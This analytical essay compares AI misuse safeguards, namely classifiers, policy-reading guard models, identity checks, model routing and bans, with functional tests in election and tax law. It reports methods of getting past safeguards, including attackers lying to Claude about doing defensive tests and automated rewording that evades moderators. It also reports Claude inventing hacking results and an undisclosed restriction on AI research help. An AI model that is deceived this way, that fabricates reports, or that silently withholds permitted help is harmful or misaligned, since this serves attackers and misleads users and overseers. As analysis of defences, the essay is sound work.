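| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
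| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers need less extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra for one of the company's larger models, down from 23.7%.

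The refusal rate fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure of 87%. That figure is the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a small sample and a system with a different constitution. Compared with the old design in the table, the drop is about 30%, and the final version refused slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. At the first system's rate, testers would find three or four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but there is about a 12% chance that they would find one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

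### A model that reads the policy

The classifiers Anthropic trains this way do not use the constitution when they make a decision. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download in two sizes. It takes a policy written by the developer and the content to judge, which can be a message, an answer or a whole chat. It then reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict, which makes it the closest technical counterpart to a court applying a standard. A campaign policy could refer to "advocacy, direct or implied", and the model would have to decide whether a particular text fits.

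In principle, a new phrase with the same evident meaning should not get past such a model. A developer can also change the policy and apply the new version immediately. OpenAI trained an internal predecessor, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts, so how it applies a policy depends on those past judgments as well as the policy's text.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives accuracies of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. The test applied several policies to each text and counted the model as correct only if it was right about all of them, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the model did worse than a coin toss on each policy. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would score only 48%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies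 it used. The much larger GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2% on the same test, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

Long policies with exceptions are much harder for it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules were broken in each of 1,000 conversations, under policies of roughly 16 to 33 rules. The table shows how often a model named exactly the right set, which usually contained about six rules.

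| Type of policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| The same kinds of rules, with invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Naming the exact set is a strict test, since a company often needs to know only whether a message breaks any rule. But the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a practical problem, because real usage policies contain many exceptions. The model did far better when researchers organised the relevant rules and asked about one at a time, so its main difficulty was combining the rules of a long policy. A company can split its policy in the same way, but it must then run the model once for each rule.

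A model can have the whole policy and still react to surface features. Zhang, He and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether they agreed with the statement. GPT-5.5 sometimes concluded that a chatbot endorsed a claim when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. *LPG* (2026) reports that models reasoning freely about a policy also tend to skim it and fall back on their earlier safety training.

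Even so, the text of the policy does affect the verdicts. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to short descriptions of Bluesky's categories, general-purpose models flagged roughly half as many posts and agreed more closely with the human reviewers. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a newer guard model of the same name, which also reads a developer's policy, classified 89.3% of cases correctly on one test and 71.8% on another.

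OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own model, and that the model takes too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI runs small classifiers first and uses Safety Reasoner only on the content they flag. Even then, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

The report also warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented policy language. Someone who appeals a verdict might receive an explanation based on a rule that doesn't exist. According to the documentation page *gpt oss safeguard*, Mozilla.ai's software for running the model outputs a verdict with no calibrated probability. A developer who wants fewer false positives can't raise a threshold, as Anthropic can, and has to rewrite the policy instead.

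### Whether the same case gets the same ruling

Two courts reached opposite conclusions about Harvey Furgatch's advertisement. Similarly, a model can give conflicting answers about the same text. OpenAI's report doesn't measure how often gpt-oss-safeguard does this, so the best evidence comes from similar systems.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports tests of models that checked contracts against an organisation's policies. Repeated runs sometimes produced different decisions even with the models' randomness setting at zero, mainly where the policy or the contract was ambiguous. The paper's proposed system, which breaks each decision into smaller steps, gave the same answer in all ten runs for 97% of decisions. Inconsistency is tolerable if it is confined to close cases, since human judges disagree about those too.

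Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) report a more troubling failure in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. They asked four small commercial models to judge records of AI agents' behaviour, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three people confirmed. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes caused by rerunning the model. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were in clear cases. Moving an exception to a different place in the policy was the most disruptive edit for three of the four models.

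A policy writer could therefore change who gets blocked just by tidying up a document. Rewording caused no extra verdict changes in the larger GPT-5.6-sol, so better models may solve much of this problem. However, 31% of the verdict changes it did make were in clear cases. When Weng and colleagues made the policy more lenient, 32% to 71% of the small models' verdicts changed, nearly always in the expected direction, so the models were following the policy as well as reacting to how it was written.

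Deliberate rewording is a tougher test. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), repeated automated rewording got past the strongest moderator tested in 73.0% of cases, but in only 12% when the model doing the rewording mostly refused. The 73% figure can't be compared directly with the one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's system, because *EvoHarmBench* counted individual messages that got through, while Anthropic counted approaches that worked on most of a set of questions in one narrow field.

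Waibl and colleagues compared designs more fairly by running the same tests on all of them. General-purpose models had no advantage over the best specialised classifiers on plainly worded requests. On disguised requests, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate in three of four test sets, and a lower median false positive rate. They were also slower, and the leading commercial models cost ten to a hundred times as much per check.

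### A million exchanges

Whether a broad functional test is practical for a company depends heavily on how often the test flags permitted messages. Suppose users have a million exchanges with a model, 100 of which break the policy, and a classifier catches 95 of those. The table uses Anthropic's figures of 0.38% and 0.05% as false positive rates and assumes staff spend five minutes reviewing each flagged exchange.

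| | False positive rate of 0.38% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 95 | 95 |
| Permitted exchanges flagged | 3,800 | 500 |
| Share of flagged exchanges that were permitted | 98% | 84% |
| Staff time for review | 325 hours | 50 hours |

Both classifiers are right about more than 99% of permitted exchanges, but most of the people they flag have done nothing wrong. The classifier with the higher false positive rate flags 40 such people for every real violation, and the other flags about five. The false positive rate would have to fall below 0.01% for even half of the flagged exchanges to be violations.

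The Bluesky study shows the same effect with real posts. A Gemini 3.5 model applied the full policy to posts that Bluesky had already labelled. The researchers judged 84% of these posts to be violations, and 12% of the posts the model flagged were permitted. In the random sample, only 2.7% of posts were violations, and 45% of the flagged posts were permitted. This share was higher because violations were so rare, even though the model flagged only about 15 of the 973 permitted posts (1.5%). It flagged roughly two-thirds of the permitted posts in the labelled set, which were presumably harder to judge.

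Anthropic's 0.05% also comes from a narrow subject that few people ask about, while a full usage policy covers fraud, harassment, election deception and much else. If a company ran 20 classifiers, each with a false positive rate of 0.05% and each making its mistakes on different exchanges, they would flag about 10,000 of every million permitted exchanges. Many of those subjects would probably have higher false positive rates, because the permitted and prohibited versions of a message can be identical. For example, an honest campaign text and one that hides its sponsor may differ only in a fact that appears nowhere in the conversation.

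A company can tolerate far more false positives if a flag leads to something milder than a refusal. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, or 55,000 in a million. Refusing that many would make the product unpleasant to use, but a second check barely affects the user.

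## Checks on who is asking and what they do over time

A classifier that reads a request together with its answer still judges one exchange at a time, and one exchange doesn't always reveal a violation. A harmful project can consist of requests that are each acceptable. Two people can also make the same request for different purposes. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which a programmer might make to fix them or an attacker might make to exploit them. Neither has to word the request carefully, because it is an ordinary one. To tell them apart, a company has to find out who is asking or look at what else they have done.

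### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' computers. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

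Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators lied. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. The lie was plausible because companies do hire testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Each task also looked legitimate on its own, and Claude did not have the context that would have shown their real purpose.

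Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't say when it began or how much Claude had done by then. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as they found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. A check on behaviour over time therefore detected an attack that checks on single messages had missed, but it did not prevent the handful of break-ins that succeeded.

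Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. This is the best-known figure from the case and the easiest to dispute. Anthropic bases it on the pattern and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. Nobody can type that fast, but the operators had also built software that tracked the attack and moved it from one stage to the next, so the speed doesn't establish how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic also doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work.

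Outsiders can't check much of the rest either. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other security teams could use to search their own systems. It also gave no evidence for attributing the attack to China. It did disclose that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check everything, which makes the attack look less impressive.

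### Following an account

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates cases like this one. The team gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts involved.

An account's history can reveal a purpose that no single request does. Someone who asks about the weaknesses of one company's network may well be its administrator, but that is probably not true of someone who asks the same about 30 unrelated organisations, although a large security testing firm might have a legitimate reason to. Rewording the requests does little to hide this pattern, since the targets stay the same.

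Full investigations seem to be rare compared with the 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025. When Anthropic studied the techniques of users it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, it had enough detail to assess 832 accounts thoroughly. The larger figure covers every kind of violation, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest most bans rest on much less evidence than the espionage case did.

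An account's history is also misleading if someone other than its owner is using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, the code that lets a customer's software connect to an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such activity appears to come from an ordinary paying customer, and disabling the key also interrupts that customer's service.

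The same report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators found the operating model of the 2025 campaign among every class of attacker, from state services to people working alone. These cases show that a company can't limit its investigations to users with the resources of a government. They can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases.

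### Proof of identity

The 2025 attackers could pass as security testers because anyone can type such a claim into a chat, and Claude had no way to check it. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which requires proof of identity before relaxing a model's safeguards. In April, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to its help page, OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers above standard access.

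| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any user | Approved organisations and approved adults | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions |
| What changes | Nothing | Some general-purpose models refuse less security work | More models refuse less, and specialised security models become available |
| Intended work | Reviewing and fixing code | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking that fixes work | Authorised break-in tests and research on how to exploit flaws |

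An individual who wants Blue access needs a paid plan and a physical security key for logging in. The applicant must also pass a government ID check by the company Persona, and OpenAI considers other signals such as the condition of the device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers.

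Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. When OpenAI described the programme in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it still blocked approved defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware or breaking into third parties' systems. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in November, requires another approval besides Red. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for high-risk work.

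OpenAI said in April that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. Some of its criteria are clear and objective, such as whether an applicant has a security key. But OpenAI also considers risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is as open-ended as any legal standard. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, so an applicant may never learn why they failed. Furgatch, by contrast, got a written explanation with the ruling on his advertisement, although it took six years.

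Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, it gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under this programme, called *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, choosing those where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

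Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. But Project Glasswing reached few of the people who might have used Claude Mythos well. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of these.

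### What a passport doesn't prove

Whether a break-in test is legal depends mainly on whether the system's owner agreed to it, and an ID check doesn't establish that. But it does increase the consequences of lying, because a banned user who verified with their own passport will find it harder to come back than one who can open another anonymous account. Business Standard reported that when OpenAI introduced ID checks for developers in 2025, it let each document verify only one organisation every 90 days. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI tells applicants that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

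A genuine professional record isn't proof of good intentions either. One extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim was true, this person could have shown OpenAI evidence of legitimate security work.

Security keys guard against a different danger, someone taking over a verified account. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. This restriction would have made a stolen API key much less useful to the criminals who used one for three weeks.

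Election law has long relied on disclosure and on who pays for an ad, and sponsors responded by using front groups such as "Citizens for Better Medicare". A hostile government could similarly set up a real security company with real employees, whose passports would not reveal who was funding them. Voters, journalists and opponents can at least search a campaign's public filings for the people behind a name. Outsiders can't do the same with OpenAI's verification records, which are private.

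OpenAI also deliberately gives different people different answers to the same request, the kind of unequal treatment Chief Justice Roberts wanted to avoid in election law. This is easier to defend in computer security, where the owner's permission separates a test from a crime, and where someone who fails the check gets a less helpful model instead of being prosecuted.

### Handing requests to a weaker model

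Most users will never apply for special access, so a company also has to decide what to give them. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users, with some safeguards lifted, and as Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has classifiers that hand riskier requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

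The classifiers look for offensive hacking, much of the biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and a few tasks in advanced AI development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that users see a notice when the model changes. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

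Routing still depends on recognising risky requests, so a request that the classifiers miss goes to the stronger model. But wrongly rerouting a request does less harm than wrongly refusing it. A student whose harmless question goes to Opus will usually still get a good answer, so Anthropic can flag more requests than it could reasonably refuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that the switch happens in under 5% of sessions. Some of those sessions presumably did involve dangerous requests, so the figure isn't a false positive rate, but Anthropic acknowledged at launch that they would also include some legitimate scientific and security work.

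Specialists bear most of the burden. Anthropic recommends against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research and drug development. The classifiers also check files, search results and everything else the model reads, so a researcher can trigger the switch with a document that somebody else wrote.

Anthropic suggests that users edit a blocked message and try again. This is reasonable advice for people flagged by mistake, but anyone else can follow it too. To discourage coordinated attempts to get past the classifiers, Anthropic charges for requests it blocks before any answer appears, but only in biology, model copying and AI development. It doesn't charge for such blocks in security, where false positives are more common. Someone who keeps rewording a hacking request therefore pays nothing for blocks before an answer appears, although an account-level check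 could detect a long series of refusals.

A weaker model limits what an attacker can achieve, but it may not stop the attack. Apart from one case of model copying, all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Fable's flagged requests go to Opus. The fallback therefore relies on Opus's own safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and pointed to their safeguards. That is encouraging, but the public could use Fable for only about two of the nine months the report covers.

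Anthropic also damaged trust in the method by not telling users, at first, when it was restricting Fable 5's help with advanced AI research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called this "secret sabotage", as Silicon Canals reported. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that it widened the gap between Anthropic and independent researchers, because Anthropic's own teams worked without the restriction. Anthropic conceded that it had set the safeguards too strictly and agreed to notify users. Users who don't know about a restriction may blame their own work for the poor result instead of complaining or going elsewhere.

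### Privacy and exclusion

A company can track behaviour over time only if it keeps records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began storing all traffic to them for 30 days, even for businesses whose contracts had promised that it would store nothing. Customers objected, although Forrester notes that Anthropic did not train on the data, logged any staff access and deleted nearly all of it after 30 days. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch* reports that with the next versions, Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that it described as offering the same privacy as storing nothing.

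OpenAI had a similar dispute in the autumn. It told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to build competing products. Johnson reports that OpenAI then said members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. But members still can't opt out of monitoring, and security researchers often handle details of unfixed flaws.

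Independent researchers also have fewer options than companies. They can't apply for Daybreak Red, so they normally can't use OpenAI's specialised security models. Under Daybreak Blue, newer general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. These rules are simple to apply, but they use a person's employer and location as a stand-in for trustworthiness, and they will exclude some skilled people who find flaws in their spare time.

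Even people who qualify can fail the check. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug-bounty hunter, reported that the verification process kept failing and restarting. According to the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another applicant passed Persona's ID check but was still told that OpenAI couldn't verify them or that their account was ineligible. The same person had instantly passed the check for Anthropic's own verification programme. These complaints don't show how often verification fails, because people post on a support forum when something has gone wrong. OpenAI has, however, admitted to a wider technical fault in its verification process. After correcting it, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue members and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

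Even a criterion as clear as nationality is of little use to a company that can't reliably check it. This problem led to the most drastic exclusion. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored them on July 1, after the government lifted the order (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

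### Moving to another provider

Each company can watch and ban only its own users. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic could see what the attackers did with Claude, but not what they did with other companies' models before or after the bans. It shared information with the authorities and other companies, which may help them recognise the attackers.

Sharing doesn't help with open-weight models, because people can download them and run them on their own computers, where nobody can close an account or ask for a passport. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards against misuse.

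If that forecast is right, a restricted release mainly gives defenders a head start. By June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. Once users have installed the fix for a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use. But Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws was now the slowest part of the work, so much of the head start could be gone before defenders have fixed what they found.

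## What the cases share and where they differ

Moving to another AI provider takes an attacker some effort, whereas deleting "vote for" from an advertisement took most sponsors almost none. Computer scientists have a simple model for comparing such efforts, which comes from strategic classification, the design of tests for people who can change what the test measures.

### When a change pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a test and the other, after seeing it, can change the features it measures, at a cost. If passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −1, a player who would otherwise fail gains 2 by passing, so they make the change only if it costs less than 2. Suppose a school learns that children from homes with many books do better, and starts to favour them in admissions. Books are cheap, so parents can fill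 an attic with books nobody reads.

The unread books get the child admitted without making the child a better student. This is gaming, as *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines it, because it changes the classification but not the quality the classification is supposed to track. A change that affects both is improvement. Hardt and colleagues also mention a spammer whose message links to malware. Removing the link might get the message past a filter, but it would no longer serve the spammer's purpose.

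A rule can therefore work if changing the feature is more trouble than it is worth to the violator, or if changing it also removes the harm. The magic words test usually met neither condition, because most sponsors could easily drop the words and still have an ad that worked as an appeal to vote.

Checks add to the cost of gaming. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, express this as a sum:

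cost of faking = cost of the change + (chance of detection × loss if caught)

In their example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6, or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught lying loses the loan, worth 1, and pays a penalty of 1. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the same applicant earns the credential. Whether people can game a feature depends on both the feature and how often somebody checks it.

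The model explains only deliberate evasion, so it doesn't account for the candidates who left out the magic words when they had no legal reason to. People also calculate less carefully than the model assumes, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites evidence that real manipulation differs substantially from rational manipulation. The difficulty of gaming a rule can also change. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) cites studies in which lax oversight or a platform's design made gaming easier. Language models have probably made wording easier to change too, since they can paraphrase a script in seconds.

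### Five features compared

The table ranks five features from this history by how well a rule based on them should resist evasion.

| Feature | What a violator gives up by changing it | Whether the change removes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the answer | The harmful information itself | Usually |
| Verified identity | Time and money, for another person's documents or a front company | No |
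| Air date | The weeks when an ad is most useful | Partly, since an ad in June probably sways fewer voters |
| Payer | Little for a new name, more for a different source of money | Not if only the name changes |
| Words | Almost nothing for most ads | No |

The order of the middle three is debatable. A foreign intelligence service could set up a front company more easily than a campaign could move election day, so the air date would be the stronger feature against that opponent. There is good evidence, though, that dates matter to advertisers. Lupia noted that even James Gibson, the expert on the other side, didn't dispute that interest groups' ads about candidates clustered in the last weeks before the election. And Wisconsin Right to Life fought a three-year lawsuit rather than run its ads only outside the restricted period.

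A rule that relies on the payer's name is easy to evade because sponsors could invent names like "Citizens for Better Medicare". A rule that traces the money is harder to evade. A corporation can satisfy it by paying for its ad from a separate political fund raised from willing donors, which is what the law was meant to achieve.

Rules keyed to the content of the answer rank highest for resistance to evasion because that content is what the user asked for. Someone who rewords a question until the model gives a harmless answer has gained nothing. But a rule can be hard to evade and still miss many violations. A list of software flaws doesn't show whether a security tester or a criminal asked for it, so an identity check has a better chance of telling them apart, despite its lower rank.

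### Repeated attempts

All this assumes that a violator gets one attempt. If a user can make 300 attempts to get a prohibited answer, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The user therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that each failure carries a 10% chance of a ban. An attempt can end in success (1%), in a failure and a ban (9.9%), or in a failure after which the user can try again (89.1%). Only the first two end the process, so the chance of ever succeeding is:

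0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Chance of success on one account |
|---|---|
| None | 95% within 300 attempts |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

A small risk of a ban protects more than a large improvement in the model would. To get the same 9% over 300 attempts without bans, a developer would need to cut each attempt's success rate from 1% to about 0.03%.

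The protection from bans disappears if the user can replace a banned account. Someone who makes 300 attempts will lose about 30 accounts but still have a 95% chance of success. Getting 30 passports is much harder than getting 30 email addresses, so an identity check makes bans far more effective even if it reveals nothing about a user's intentions.

Bans also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's latest classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If each of those refusals carried a 10% chance of a ban, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests in a year would have about a 5% chance of losing their account. A company can reduce this risk by waiting for a pattern of refusals before banning anyone, but that gives violators more attempts. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best level of checking is the minimum that deters gaming, because any more only adds false accusations.

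Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate an evader's chances. A 1% success rate could mean that every request succeeds once in 100 tries, or that one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed request 300 times achieves nothing. People also learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better than their first. But twenty refusals in a row look more suspicious to the company than one, so the chance of a ban should rise with each failure.

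The calculation also treats one success as enough, which is true of a fake voter letter but not of a weapons project.

### The same pattern in tax law

This pattern would be a poor guide to AI policies if it occurred only in elections. Tax law is a useful check on whether it occurs elsewhere, because the stakes are easy to count and taxpayers have professional help in finding gaps.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. She wanted to sell the shares for herself, but she would have owed tax on a dividend if her company had given them to her directly. Instead, the company transferred them to a new corporation, which issued its own stock to her. Within days she dissolved the new corporation, which had done no other business, received the 1,000 shares and sold them. Each step matched the statute's definition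 of a "reorganization", which was taxed less.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that she had followed the terms of the statute, and that anyone may reduce their taxes by means the law permits. It still ruled against her because the plan was a transfer of shares "masquerading as a corporate reorganization". The Court applied a functional test to a statute written in terms of form, four decades before it adopted a test based on explicit words in election law.

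Lower courts developed the idea into the economic-substance doctrine, and Congress put it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The second condition concerns intent, which Chief Justice Roberts refused to consider in election law.

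The most recent big case resembles the issue ads. In 2018, the telecommunications company Liberty Global found a mismatch between two provisions of a new tax law. Over four days that December, it carried out a plan called "Project Soy", which had gone through 16 versions by then. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In the fourth, an affiliate sold its stake in a Belgian company to Liberty Global's British parent, and the paper earnings supported a deduction that cancelled the tax on a $2.4 billion gain. Liberty Global later sued for a refund of about $110 million. It admitted that the first three steps met neither condition of the test, but argued that the test was irrelevant because the company had complied with the code mechanically.

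In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. Liberty Global had also argued that some of the steps were ordinary business transactions, which the doctrine did not cover. Judge Murphy answered that if this second argument succeeded, advisers would soon "inoculate" complicated schemes by including a few ordinary steps. Under Roberts's test, an advertiser can do much the same by giving an ad one other reasonable reading. The appeals court guarded against inoculation by judging all four steps together, as an AI company does when it looks at an account's whole history.

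This approach creates uncertainty. Judge Eid, dissenting, thought the ruling gave the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked. The Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), over the objections of three judges, who pointed out that the Tax Court had decided in 2025 that judges must first determine separately whether the doctrine is relevant. A D.C. Bar event in January 2026, with speakers from the tax authority and the Justice Department, was advertised with the line that after 15 years "we are still debating what it means".

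Officials were wary of the test too. Hani and Tebbs (2024), in *Longstanding Questions on Economic Substance Penalties Resurface Amidst Rising Tide of Cases*, report that from 2011, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examiners needed an executive's approval to use the economic substance doctrine. They also had to review 18 factors that counted against using it and answer seven further questions. The IRS dropped most of these requirements in 2022. By June 2024, courts had issued fewer than 15 decisions on the 2010 provision.

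There is some evidence that tests like this work. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, compared companies in countries that adopted or strengthened a broad rule against tax avoidance with companies elsewhere. Avoidance fell significantly after the change, including under rules based on economic substance, and it fell most among the companies that had avoided the most tax. Countries that adopt such a rule may also tighten enforcement at the same time, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, in *More Is Not Always Better*, are less positive about the European Union's many measures since 2015, which closed particular routes but seem to have raised little extra revenue compared with the complexity and compliance costs they added.

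Taxpayers also adapt to a functional test. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) thinks courts have stretched the 2010 provision too far, and advises companies to keep records from the time of a deal that show its business purpose. This is reasonable for an honest company, but a dishonest one can do it too. Such records help a company meet the condition about purpose but help much less with the one about economic position, which is a good reason to have both conditions.

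### Differences between courts and AI companies

The comparison with law is less reliable on who gets the benefit of the doubt. Roberts gave it to the speaker because the Constitution protects speech. Cowx and Kerr found that anti-avoidance rules had the strongest effect in countries where the taxpayer carries the burden of proof. So if the functional-equivalent test let many ads through, that may be largely because ties went to the speaker, and a functional test without that rule could be stricter. An AI company can resolve doubts against the user when the subject is nerve agents and in the user's favour when it is a tax bill.

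Courts also act late. The ruling in Furgatch came after six years and the one in Liberty Global after more than seven, so the law has to rely on the threat of a penalty. For a transaction without economic substance, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts, and good faith is no defence. Suppose a scheme saves $100. If it fails, the company owes the $100 plus a $20 penalty. Leaving aside fees and interest, a company that cares only about money gains on average by trying it unless the chance of losing exceeds 83%, or 71% at the higher rate.

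An AI company can withhold an answer immediately, so the size of the penalty matters less. It needs this advantage because a ban is a trivial loss to someone with a free account, though a serious one to a business whose product depends on the model. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's formula, an enforcer with weak penalties has to detect more violations, which for an AI company means reading more of what its users write.

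Legislatures publish their rules, while a company can publish its policy and keep the details of its classifiers secret. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that it lasts, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a test from its results. Chatbot users get those results within seconds. Secrecy also leaves honest users guessing why the company refused them. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites work on this "price of opacity" and a separate finding that partial disclosure can make a classifier more accurate. Publishing the policy but not the detector is a sensible compromise, provided people can appeal.

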